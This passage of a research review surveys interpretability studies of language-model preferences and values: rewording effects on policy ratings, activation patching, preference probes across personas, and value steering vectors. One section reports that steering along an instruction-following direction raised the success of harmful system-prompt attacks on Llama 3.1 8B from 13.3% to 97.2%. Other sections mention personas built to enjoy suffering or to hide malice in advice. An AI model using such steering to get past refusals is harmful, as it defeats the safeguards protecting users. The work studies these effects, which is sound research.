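Questions where the model has almost no preference between the options are the most useful for comparing the stability of its answers and its activations. When the model strongly prefers one option, almost any measure will look stable, so a probe of the activations shows an advantage only if its scores stay stable on questions where the model's answers change.

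## Where inside the model does a change of wording change the answer?

When a change in a sentence's grammar lowers a model's rating of a policy, where the difference first appears inside the model can help explain the cause. A difference that appears only where the model picks an answer label would favour readout distortion, while a different evaluation already present in the activations on the words describing the policy would favour inherited instability.

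Reversing the order of a survey question's options cannot affect activations on the text before them, so any effect on the answer must arise at the options or later. In a choice between two outcomes, however, the options are what the model evaluates, and it processes the second after the first, so its evaluation of an outcome may depend on the order. When a statement is reworded, the effect could begin at any layer, from the first changed word onwards.

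### Six ways to rewrite a political statement

Huang and colleagues studied rewording with 239 English policy statements from voting advice applications, the questionnaires that match voters with parties. Two of their six types of rewrite reverse the meaning, either with "not" or with an opposite such as "unable" for "able". The other four preserve it. They switch between active and passive, use an it-cleft ("It is the certificate that organisers should be able to request"), use a wh-cleft ("What organisers should be able to request is a certificate"), or replace a verb with a phrase such as "make a request for". The reversals came from an existing dataset. Qwen3-8B produced the other rewrites for the statements that allowed them, from 122 for the verb phrases to 238 for the wh-clefts.

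Four models rated every version from 1 to 7 in the role of a voter. In the table, a reversal counts as a flip when the model doesn't change sides. The last three columns show the sampling, wording and item variances as typical gaps in rating points, calculated as the square root of twice each variance. For Gemma-3-4B, the three variances are 0.09, 0.76 and 2.29.

| Model | Flip rates across the six rewrites | Gap between two ratings of one sentence | Gap between original and it-cleft | Gap between two different policies |
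|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.5–27.0% | 0.42 | 1.23 | 2.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0–19.0% | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0–23.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0–14.3% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The policy itself affects the ratings most, and sampling affects them least. It-clefts moved the ratings more than any other meaning-preserving rewrite, while the verb phrases moved them least. Reversals produced more flips than meaning-preserving rewrites. Combining rewrites generally made the answers less consistent. When a sentence contained both a negation and a wh-cleft, Qwen3-4B failed to reverse its answer 48% of the time. Two meaning-preserving rewrites in one sentence flipped the smaller models' answers in 7% to 17% of cases, but the larger models' answers in about 3% at most.

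The larger models look steadier partly because their ratings lie closer to neutral. In both Gemma models, the rating gap caused by an it-cleft is about 57% of the gap between two different policies, so the 12-billion-parameter model is about as sensitive to this construction as the smaller model, relative to its narrower range of ratings. For passives, the ratio falls from 52% in the smaller model to 37% in the larger one. The flip rates also count only answers with a clear leaning, which excludes more of the larger models' answers. Only slightly more than half of Gemma-3-12B's answers showed a clear leaning, as did between 40% and 56% of Qwen3-14B's.

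These results establish that grammar moves the ratings by much more than chance does. Either hypothesis could explain them.

### Swapping one activation at a time

To find where the shift occurs, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the rewritten statement and replaced activations with ones stored from the run on the original. They tested three vectors from every layer, one at a time: the attention output, the MLP output, and the block output, which is the residual stream after the layer has added both.

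All the swaps took place at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating. The two versions of a statement often differ in length, so their words don't line up one to one, but both prompts end with the same token.

Each run gives a probability for every rating from 1 to 7. Huang and colleagues compared these distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, it treats a move from 6 to 2 as larger than a move from 6 to 5. With F(k) as the probability of a rating of k or lower, the distance is

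$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{7}\left|F_p(k)-F_q(k)\right|$$

The restoration score R is then the share of the distance between the two answers that a swap removes.

Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between 5 and 6 for the original statement, and evenly between 3 and 4 for the rewrite. The distance is 2 points. If a swap makes the model answer 5 every time, the remaining distance is 0.5, so R is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A negative R means the swap moved the answer further from the original one.

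Swapping block outputs in the middle and late layers restored the original answer best in both model families. Swapping only an attention or MLP output had much less effect, and in the larger models it mainly moved the rating towards neutral.

The design guarantees part of this pattern. The model computes its answer from the last layer's block output at the last token, so a swap there must give an R of 1 whatever caused the difference. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which applied a similar ratio to syllogisms, left out the final layer for essentially this reason. In the earliest layers, the last token has taken in little of the statement, so a swap there can't change the answer much. R therefore has to rise from near 0 to 1 somewhere, and the depth at which it rises is the informative part.

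A climb in the middle layers means that enough information to change the answer has reached the last token by then. That information could be a changed evaluation of the policy, as inherited instability predicts. It could also be an unchanged evaluation plus a trace of the grammar that distorts the rating in later layers. The swap replaces the whole block output, including both the evaluation and any trace of the grammar, so the result favours neither hypothesis.

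The evidence on meaning-preserving rewrites is also thin. Huang and colleagues patched only the types that produced enough flips, which were passives and both kinds of cleft in Gemma-3-4B, and it-clefts in Qwen3-4B. For negations and opposites, they used pairs where the model had correctly reversed its answer. The results for the two larger models therefore concern a correct response to a change in meaning. They found similar curves for meaning-preserving and meaning-changing rewrites, and suggest that a largely shared mechanism carries the shift to the final rating. But almost any two prompts with different answers would produce a rising curve at the last token.

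### A swap can work far from where the difference began

An exploratory experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that swapping activations can work far from where a difference originates. The model OLMo-2-13B read an active sentence, such as one about a linguist seeing a student, then completed its passive version, "the student will be seen by the". The effective place to swap activations was the subject of the first sentence in early layers and the final token in late layers. The information had moved from the subject to the final token, so a study that patched only the final token would have missed where it started.

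The weights responsible for a change in answers can be in yet another place. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a different task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Post-training made their answers less accurate on average. In two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, swapping activations transferred the change only at positions after the text.

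Laubrock also provides good evidence that a model can represent information correctly but fail to use it in its answers. In every model, linear probes distinguished true from false negated factual statements at or near the maximum possible accuracy, but several base models did not use that information when answering. Post-training corrected the answers. By the middle layers, the correction was located in the activations on tokens after the statement. In shallower layers, activations on the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of four models.

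A model can therefore represent something correctly and still answer as if it did not, as readout distortion requires. This supports the hypothesis about values only indirectly, because the comparison is between training stages rather than wordings, and because the probe can be checked against the known truth value of a factual statement, which a political preference doesn't have.

Two wordings could produce similar activations and still lead to different answers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examined words with two meanings and found final-layer activations that looked alike but led to different predictions when swapped. A small difference in activations can have a large effect on the prediction if it lies in a direction that the model uses.

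### Asking for the right options or the wrong ones

Researchers have also used activation swaps to study changes in the instruction. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reason step by step and pick out either the correct options or the wrong ones. The task tests knowledge and reasoning, not values. It used 4,607 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 1,015 from a Chinese medical exam.

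Gao and colleagues added an untrained marker token to the end of each prompt in a pair and padded the instructions so that the marker was at the same position in both. The marker's activations under the two instructions overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and separated less clearly in later layers. The separation stayed low when they shuffled the instruction labels. They then swapped the marker's activations between the paired prompts, across layers 11–20 in Qwen and 21–40 in GLM.

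The exchange raised accuracy in all eight combinations of model, exam and instruction, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Of the questions the models answered correctly under at least one instruction, the share they answered correctly under both also rose, from 73–79% to 77–82%.

Controls suggest that the content of the exchanged activations matters. On a similarity scale where 1 means an essentially unchanged reply, the median was 0.88 after the exchange, 0.66 when Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros, and 0.62 when they used activations drawn at random from other prompts. In a separate test that scored the option letters directly, adding the marker without any exchange changed the number of correct answers on the medical exam by at most three.

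But accuracy rose in both directions of the exchange, so the exchange did not simply transfer the effect of the instruction. If the marker's activations carried all of that effect, the two prompts would have traded answers, and their overlap would have stayed the same. In Qwen, exchanges in layers 3–5 and 25–28 also shifted the output probabilities slightly more than the exchange in layers 11–20, where the separation was clearest.

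When Gao and colleagues swapped activations at the last ordinary token of a prompt without the marker, the replies hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.98. Huang and colleagues had found the last token very effective. The length of the replies probably explains the difference. Huang's models computed a single digit at that token, whereas Gao's wrote up to 1,024 tokens and could draw on the instruction again at every step.

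The separation in the middle layers is weak evidence for inherited instability. It shows that an instruction can change the model's internal state well before the answer, and that altering this state changes predictions. But a model can't follow the instruction without representing whether to list right or wrong options, so the two states could differ even if the model evaluated every option the same way.

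### Choosing an option and naming its letter

Multiple-choice questions require the model to turn its chosen option into a letter, and this extra step could distort the readout. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this step in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions and a task that only required finding a colour named in the prompt. They trained probes to identify the winning option from activations at several points after the list of options.

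To separate an option from its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in the same order, so a list might run C, A, D, B. Immediately after the last option, middle-layer activations indicated the chosen option's place in the list but not its new letter. Close to the answer, late-layer activations indicated the letter instead. They conclude that the models first select an option and later bind it to the letter they must write.

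Earlier work is consistent with this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that a small set of specialised components selects and promotes the answer letter. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, varied the answer's position and letter separately and found evidence that models first find the position and then look up the letter.

The causal evidence for an early decision is weaker. Wong and colleagues swapped only the part of the activations that their winner probe uses. The swap had almost no effect immediately after the options but a strong effect at the last token before the answer letter. The early signal might be a by-product, or the swap might have been too narrow to capture what the model uses. In another experiment, they swapped a single direction linked to correctness at the end of each option. This restored much more of the original answer when they matched options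 by letter than by content, so some information tied to the letters is already present while the model reads the list.

Wong and colleagues did not test position or label bias, but their account suggests that the two could act at different stages. A preference for the letter A could act during the late binding step, after the model has chosen an option, which would be readout distortion. A preference for the first option could act earlier, because the model seems to represent the winner by its place in the list. The two biases can be separated experimentally. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of candidates and found that most models favoured the early ones even when the numbering ran backwards, so the bias depended on position rather than label.

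Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, provide a test of the simplest form of readout distortion, a fixed preference for certain letters added to every answer. They put 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to 41 models, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. A question whose answer stays on the same option then adds equally to every letter's count, and only questions with changing answers can make the counts uneven. This gives an exact identity:

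$$\text{unevenness of letter counts} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

Here the flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes in any rotation, and the skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Both the unevenness and the skew are standard deviations. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.02, the same as a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20.

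If a fixed letter preference were the only cause of flips, removing it would make the answers agree across rotations. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preference on a small share of the questions and divided it out of the rest. On questions with at least three options, the skew fell by about a third, but the flip rate barely changed. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities.

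This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed letter preference as the main cause of flips, at least on questions with right answers. More complicated readout distortion is still possible, because the correction used one average preference for each model and benchmark and would not remove a preference that varies from question to question. Ok and colleagues examined only output probabilities, so they could not tell whether the remaining flips come from how the model evaluates the options or from a later step.

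One experiment suggests that wording changes the answer at different places in different models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies during post-training, and removed from their activations the directions that encode the position of the selected answer. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points in DeBERTa, so its position bias was largely separable from the rest of its judgment, as readout distortion would predict. In a small model based on Qwen, the standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 points.

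## Can a model's preferences be read from its activations across topics, prompts and personas?

Swapping activations can locate where two answers diverge, but it can't show whether the activations there carry a preference, a trace of the wording or the answer itself. Another test is to train a probe on the model's choices. If the probe captures a preference, it should work on kinds of task not in its training data, and its scores should change when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues tested both predictions on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

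### Predicting choices between tasks

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: real user requests, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model saw two tasks in random order, chose one and carried it out, so its choice had a consequence, unlike a survey answer. Gilg and colleagues then trained the ridge probe described earlier to predict the fitted utilities. Because the probe is applied to one task at a time, it cannot show position bias. For Qwen, they used activations from the last token before the reply instead of the token that closes the user's message, because these predicted the utilities slightly better.

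On tasks held back from training, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives a correlation of 0.86 for its Gemma probe, which picked out the preferred task in 77% of pairs. When the researchers measured Gemma's utilities again with fresh choices, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.94, so the probe predicted the utilities nearly as well as a second measurement did.

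### Preference or topic?

Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by recognising topics. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, then trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the other, leaving out each topic in turn. The correlation fell only to about 0.83 in Gemma and stayed at about 0.87 in Qwen. Knowing that mathematics is popular doesn't help to rank requests for fiction, so the probe must use some feature that topics share. That feature might still be descriptive, such as how long or open-ended a task is.

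Gilg and colleagues trained a comparison probe on the output of a separate encoder, the text-embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to estimate how well content alone predicts preferences. The probe trained on the model's own activations predicted them better in both models, and its advantage grew on topics left out of training.

The size of that advantage depends on the encoder. The earlier report used a much smaller encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe. In the same report, activations from the pre-trained version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant, predicted the assistant's preferences on unseen topics with a correlation of 0.63. A good general representation of text therefore explains a large part of the probe's success.

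A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* argued that the rest might have the same explanation, since a chat model may simply represent tasks better than its pre-trained version. The commenter proposed training probes on one chat model's activations to predict another's choices. If each model's own activations predicted its choices best, better task representations alone would be a less likely explanation. The stronger encoder in the later paper is a partial version of this control, but it is not another chat model with preferences of its own.

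A probe's high correlation with preferences on held-out tasks from familiar topics does not show that it will work on new topics. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes did almost as well as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but their performance fell sharply on unseen topics. Many directions can thus predict preferences by tracking facts about particular topics.

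### Changing what the model prefers

A harder test changes the model's preference while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues put sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task. The earlier report covers eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with six new tasks on each. For each task, the researchers compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the probe's score.

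On the targeted tasks, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Part of that correlation comes from the direction of the changes, since a liking should raise both numbers and a dislike should lower both. In the earlier report, the correlation over all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, was 0.65.

The probe also tracked preferences in less obvious cases. Some prompts expressed a dislike of a subject, such as cheese, that then appeared in a kind of task the model usually prefers, such as a mathematics problem. The correlation on targeted tasks was 0.86. It was 0.88 when the prompt stated opposite attitudes to the subject and the kind of task, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious. The subtlest test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which expressed either a fascination with a subject or a dislike of it. The task matching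 that subject had the largest difference in probe score out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The most striking change came from an evil persona, Damien Kross, who is prompted to take pleasure in suffering and be disgusted by constructive tasks. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for harmful prompts with its scores for harmless rewrites of them. The difference, harmful minus harmless, was −4.52 for the default Assistant and +1.15 for the evil persona. The text encoder received the same persona prompt, but its difference kept the same sign. A probe that recognised only harmful content should also have kept the same sign.

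This reversal appeared only in Gemma, when the probe read the end of an assistant turn whose text the researchers had supplied. The gap shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the assistant's turn in Qwen. The encoder also separated harmful from benign prompts better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. The encoder had learned to predict the same utilities, so Gilg and colleagues accept that it may also have picked up some evaluative information. The stronger evidence for the preference vector is therefore how its scores change between personas, and that change depends on where in the conversation researchers measure them.

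### One vector, several personas

Gilg and colleagues next measured the preferences of six prompted personas in Gemma: the evil one, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. They applied the probe trained on the Assistant to activations recorded under each persona and compared its scores with that persona's utilities.

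The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that always output the Assistant's utilities would have scored about the same. The probe's predictions actually correlated with the persona's utilities at +0.243. They partly reflected the persona's preferences, but accounted for only about 6% of the variance in its utilities. Transfer was usually better. Across all 42 ordered pairs of the seven characters, including the Assistant, the average correlation was about 0.44, and in every pair the probe did better than reusing the first character's utilities.

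The probes also carried over preferences from the persona they were trained on. In the 30 pairs that didn't involve the Assistant, their scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, but only 0.43 with those of the persona they were reading. For example, the scores of a probe trained on the slacker and applied to the mathematician would typically match the slacker's preferences more closely. Training on several personas reduced the problem. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, going from one persona to four raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

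The result for the evil persona has also changed between versions of the work. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested the same Damien Kross character with a different training set, token and layer, and reported a correlation of −0.16. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they say only that some preference information transfers.

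Personas trained into a model's weights gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the baseline for every character that other researchers had trained, although Gilg and colleagues picked the best of five layers for each character. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the probe reached a correlation of 0.25, while the utilities correlated at −0.14. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's preferences at 0.05. Each probe worked well on its own persona, at 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the Assistant. The shared vector may be limited to smaller models, or to personas that a prompt can produce, and one failure in a larger model is not enough to tell which.

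### Does the vector influence choices?

To test whether the vector influences choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on 150 pairs of tasks, adding the vector for one task and subtracting it for the other. The steering strength was at most 6% of the activations' typical length. At layer 23, Gemma's rate of choosing a task was 94 percentage points higher when the steering favoured that task than when it opposed it. Steering only one task in the pair produced a difference of about 50 points. Gilg and colleagues call the range of strengths exploratory because they extended it to 6% after looking at the results.

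The earlier report found a much weaker effect, about 17 points on pairs where Gemma had no firm favourite. In that report, random vectors of equal length moved choices by an average of −0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so pushing in an arbitrary direction could not explain the effect. The choice of layer probably accounts for much of the later improvement, because steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 and the earlier report used a vector from layer 31.

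The earlier report also describes attempts to steer the model's ratings of single tasks in three answer formats. Steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect. Steering at the token that opens the model's reply raised or lowered the ratings fairly steadily in two formats but not in the third. A direction that influences choices may therefore affect a stated value in only some answer formats.

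Steering hardly worked on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, at the layer where the probe predicted utilities best (correlation 0.946), a push of 5% produced a difference of at most 6 points. Much stronger pushes there produced differences of 5 to 17 points, with no steady trend. A probe that predicts utilities accurately may therefore still not steer the model well. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible, because it sends each token through only some of the model's components. Other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single direction.

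The preference vector can change Gemma's choices, but the model does not seem to need it to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction instead reduced agreement to between 75% and 97%. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its choice over many directions, and that removing a random one disturbs some of them. The larger effect of random directions is still odd, because in a space of 5,376 dimensions a random direction accounts on average for less than 0.02% of a vector's squared length.

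A patching experiment gives tentative evidence about what the model uses instead. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and replaced the activations at the end of the user's message with those from the opposite order, which changed the chosen task in 57% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller follow-up, the swap succeeded 84% of the time with the same two tasks, 75% when the labels changed from letters to numbers, and 31% when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. This suggests that the activations partly encode the preferred task's position in the prompt, whatever the task is, but depend more on which task the model preferred.

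### Preference or obedience?

A simpler explanation for the persona results is that the model follows a prompt such as "You hate cheese", and the probe detects how well each task fits those instructions. Gilg and colleagues offer several replies to this objection in an appendix.

Their most persuasive reply comes from steering. The evil persona chose the benign task when they steered towards it. If the vector increased obedience to the prompt, adding it should have favoured the harmful task wherever they added it. Steering also kept most of its effect when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, followed by the reply "Understood." The persona then chose the steered task at rates from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the persona prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

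A conflicting prompt that expresses a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese doesn't specify how to treat a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe still tracked the model's choices, so it must reflect more than the wording of an instruction. The characters trained into Llama had no persona prompt to follow. Gilg and colleagues add that the original probe was trained without persona prompts, though they concede that this is a plausibility argument rather than a result.

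These replies make it unlikely that obedience to a persona prompt explains all the results, but a related explanation remains possible. The vector could represent something like "this is the task to do here", and its activation would then rise whether the cause was a preference, an instruction or the task's prominence in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't excluded every explanation based on instructions or prominence. It is also unclear how far the distinction between obedience and preference applies to Damien Kross, since he exists only because of a prompt and following his description may be the same as having the preferences it describes.

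### From abstract values to stories and decisions

The preference vector ranks tasks but doesn't show which values lie behind the ranking. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. They wanted to know whether a probe trained on abstract discussions of a value would also respond to concrete events and decisions involving it.

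For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. Zhang and colleagues used 720 of the 800 explanations to train linear probes on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most models, the probes worked best in the middle layers.

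They tested the probes on the remaining abstract explanations, on 800 to 1,700 stories and public texts, and on the models' own reasoning about decisions. One story, for example, was about children deciphering a diary they found in an attic, which involves curiosity without naming it. On all three kinds of text, probes generally gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values. The test on decisions was easier than it sounds, because the prompt told the model to analyse the situation from the perspective of human values, which encourages it to name them.

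A high score on these probes means that a text concerns a value, not that the model holds it. The training labels were GPT-4o's ratings of relevance, so a patriotism probe could be highly accurate even if the model rejected patriotism altogether. Gilg and colleagues measured a different quantity, because their labels came from the model's own choices.

Steering experiments come closer to testing the model's own values. Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations along each probe's direction and asked the models what they would do in 200 everyday dilemmas. Without steering, for example, Llama 3 8B chose to keep a promise to go hiking with a friend rather than attend a rare concert. When pushed towards individualism, it chose the concert. Pushing towards a value generally led the models to make the matching choice more often, and pushing against it led them to make that choice less often. Steering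 had the same effect on their judgments of whether an event was related to the value.

The design weakens this result because steering towards a value would look the same as steering towards a particular answer. The instructions for writing the dilemmas made the value-related behaviour option A, and the published examples largely follow that order. For the events, the corresponding answer was always "Yes". Some answers also suggest that steering made the concept more prominent without changing what the model favours. After being steered towards courage, Qwen3-8B judged that a story about a scientist driven by ego, "not by courage", was related to courage because the story mentioned it.

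Steering at any strength left the average judgment on the abstract texts at about 50%. The models had already judged nearly all of these texts to be clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas Zhang and colleagues had removed such clear cases from the stories and decisions. A given amount of steering barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1, which alone could explain why the abstract judgments didn't move. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that abstract values act as stable anchors, though they partly recognise the other explanation when they describe polarised judgments as resistant to steering.

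### Following a preference and staying constant

Researchers who turn to activations because stated values are unstable may expect a good probe to return one constant value. The results from Gilg and colleagues count in the probe's favour for nearly the opposite reason, because its scores changed when the model's choices did. The two expectations concern different kinds of change. Let s(i, c, f) be a probe's score for item i in context c and format f. A probe that follows preferences satisfies

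$$s(i,c_1,f) \neq s(i,c_2,f) \quad \text{when the preference for } i \text{ differs between } c_1 \text{ and } c_2$$

and a probe that is invariant to format satisfies

$$s(i,c,f_1) = s(i,c,f_2) \quad \text{when } f_1 \text{ and } f_2 \text{ ask the same thing}$$

A probe could meet either condition without meeting the other. The table shows what three idealised probes would do if the model's preference depended on its persona but not on the wording.

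| What the probe captures | Score when a persona reverses the preference | Score when only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of the task | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The current preference | Reverses | Stays the same |
| The current preference and some of the wording | Reverses | Changes |

The topic probe is the least useful, although its scores are the most stable. Under the evil persona, its scores would still indicate a dislike of harmful tasks while the model chose them, much as the text encoder's did. Stable scores across contexts are therefore no evidence that a probe measures a preference.

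The experiments with cheese, biographies and personas rule out the topic probe fairly convincingly for Gemma, but readout distortion and inherited instability both remain possible. Those two explanations concern what happens when the format changes and the preference has no reason to, whereas the experiments all changed the context and kept the wording of the task the same. The closest they came to a change that should make no difference was adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Gemma's utilities on 200 tasks then correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it, but this tested Gemma's choices, not the probe.

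A score from the preference vector reflects what a particular persona prefers under a particular prompt, mixed with some of the preferences of the persona used to train the probe. It cannot measure what Gemma values in general, because one added sentence can change the score and another persona can reverse it.

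## Does the direction a researcher finds depend on the prompts used to find it?

A linear probe's score is w · x plus a constant. The activations x depend on the prompt used during measurement, and the direction w depends on the prompts used to train the probe. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, for example, carried some of its training persona's preferences over to other personas. If two reasonable sets of training prompts give directions that score the same items differently, a researcher has to choose between two internal measures, as with two questionnaires that disagree.

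### Prompts, labels, layers and tokens

The direction a researcher finds can depend on the prompts that produce the training activations, the labels attached to those activations, and the layer and token the activations come from.

The prompts matter because activations contain much more than what the researcher wants to measure. To find a direction for security, a researcher could let the model answer ordinary questions and compare the replies that stress safety with those that don't. If the researcher instead told the model to value security, the activations would also reflect that instruction, and the direction might too.

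A probe can pick up a bias from its training labels even when the activations are free of it. Suppose a model prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones by 0.5 in log-odds and favours whichever option comes first by 1. Without position bias, it would choose the harmless task 62% of the time. If the researcher always lists the harmful task first, the log-odds of choosing the harmless one fall to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model chooses it only 38% of the time. Utilities fitted to these choices rank harmful tasks higher, so a probe trained on them learns a direction that points towards harm. Listing the harmless task first would raise its rate to 82% and exaggerate the preference.

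The usual checks would miss this error. The probe scores each task separately, so reversing the options cannot change its scores. It would also predict new choices well if the researcher collected them with the options in the same order. Gilg and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the order, but this cannot correct for anything that stays the same on every trial. For example, if the wording of the question favours cautious answers, the labels will still be biased towards caution.

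The choice of which tokens to average over can matter as much as the prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found directions for the ten Schwartz values by averaging activations over every token of a model's replies, then repeated the procedure with only five tokens per reply. They tested each direction by steering the model while it answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions from whole replies raised the score for the intended value by 2.43 points, compared with 2.10 for the first five tokens and 0.13 for the middle five. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from whole replies raised the score by 1.42 points, while those from the middle five and final five tokens each lowered it by more than a point. Part of the difference may arise because some vectors steered the model more strongly than others, since Han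 and colleagues multiplied every vector by the same number and the vectors may have had different lengths.

The best layer for steering varied too. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was between layers 12 and 15 for almost every value. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer for self-direction was 3 when the replies came from ordinary prompts and 27 when the prompts asked the model to prioritise the value. Steering the smaller model had weak effects and often backfired outside English, so some of these layer choices may be noise.

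### Values with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues mainly compared the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses on request. They took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected two sets of replies, one without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and one with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies in each set by whether they expressed the value, and its labels matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time. For each value, the researchers then calculated the difference in average activations between replies that expressed it and replies that did not, which gave an unprompted vector from the first set and a prompted vector from the second.

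The two vectors for a value pointed in similar but not identical directions. To see what each contained beyond the overlap, Han and colleagues removed from each vector v the part that lay along the other vector, u:

$$v_{\perp u} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the whole vectors and with the remainders. The table shows the average increase in the intended value's score across ten values and five languages.

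| Steering vector | Questionnaire (1–6) | Free text (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

After the overlap between the two vectors was removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the unprompted vector kept 27%. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds something distinct. In free text, however, both vectors kept about half of their effect, so the remainder of the prompted vector is stronger mainly when the model picks from a fixed list of answers.

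A further experiment suggests that prompting adds a similar component to each value's vector. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one for each of ten values, and the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.) Steering models along the average difference made them far more likely to obey a system prompt that encouraged harmful replies. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the success rate of such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

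The way Han and colleagues collected the replies may explain this. Every prompted reply came with an instruction to prioritise the value, so the replies that expressed the value were also the ones that followed the instruction. Subtracting the averages cannot separate expressing the value from following the instruction. A score on the prompted vector for benevolence would therefore partly measure obedience, and a model in a more compliant state could score higher on several values at once, including values that conflict.

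Han and colleagues found further evidence for the same conclusion when they compared their power vectors with an altruism vector that Chen and colleagues had extracted with persona-style prompts. Power and altruism should have little in common, and the unprompted power vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the altruism vector. The prompted power vector had a similarity of 0.23, probably because it and the altruism vector both came from prompts that told the model what to be like.

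The directions shared by the prompted and unprompted vectors seem to capture more of the values' meaning than the directions that distinguish prompted from unprompted expression. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The shared directions roughly reproduced this circle, but the distinguishing directions did not. This is good evidence that the shared directions represent how the values relate to each other, although a model could learn those relations from text without favouring any of the values.

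### One trait in three kinds of text

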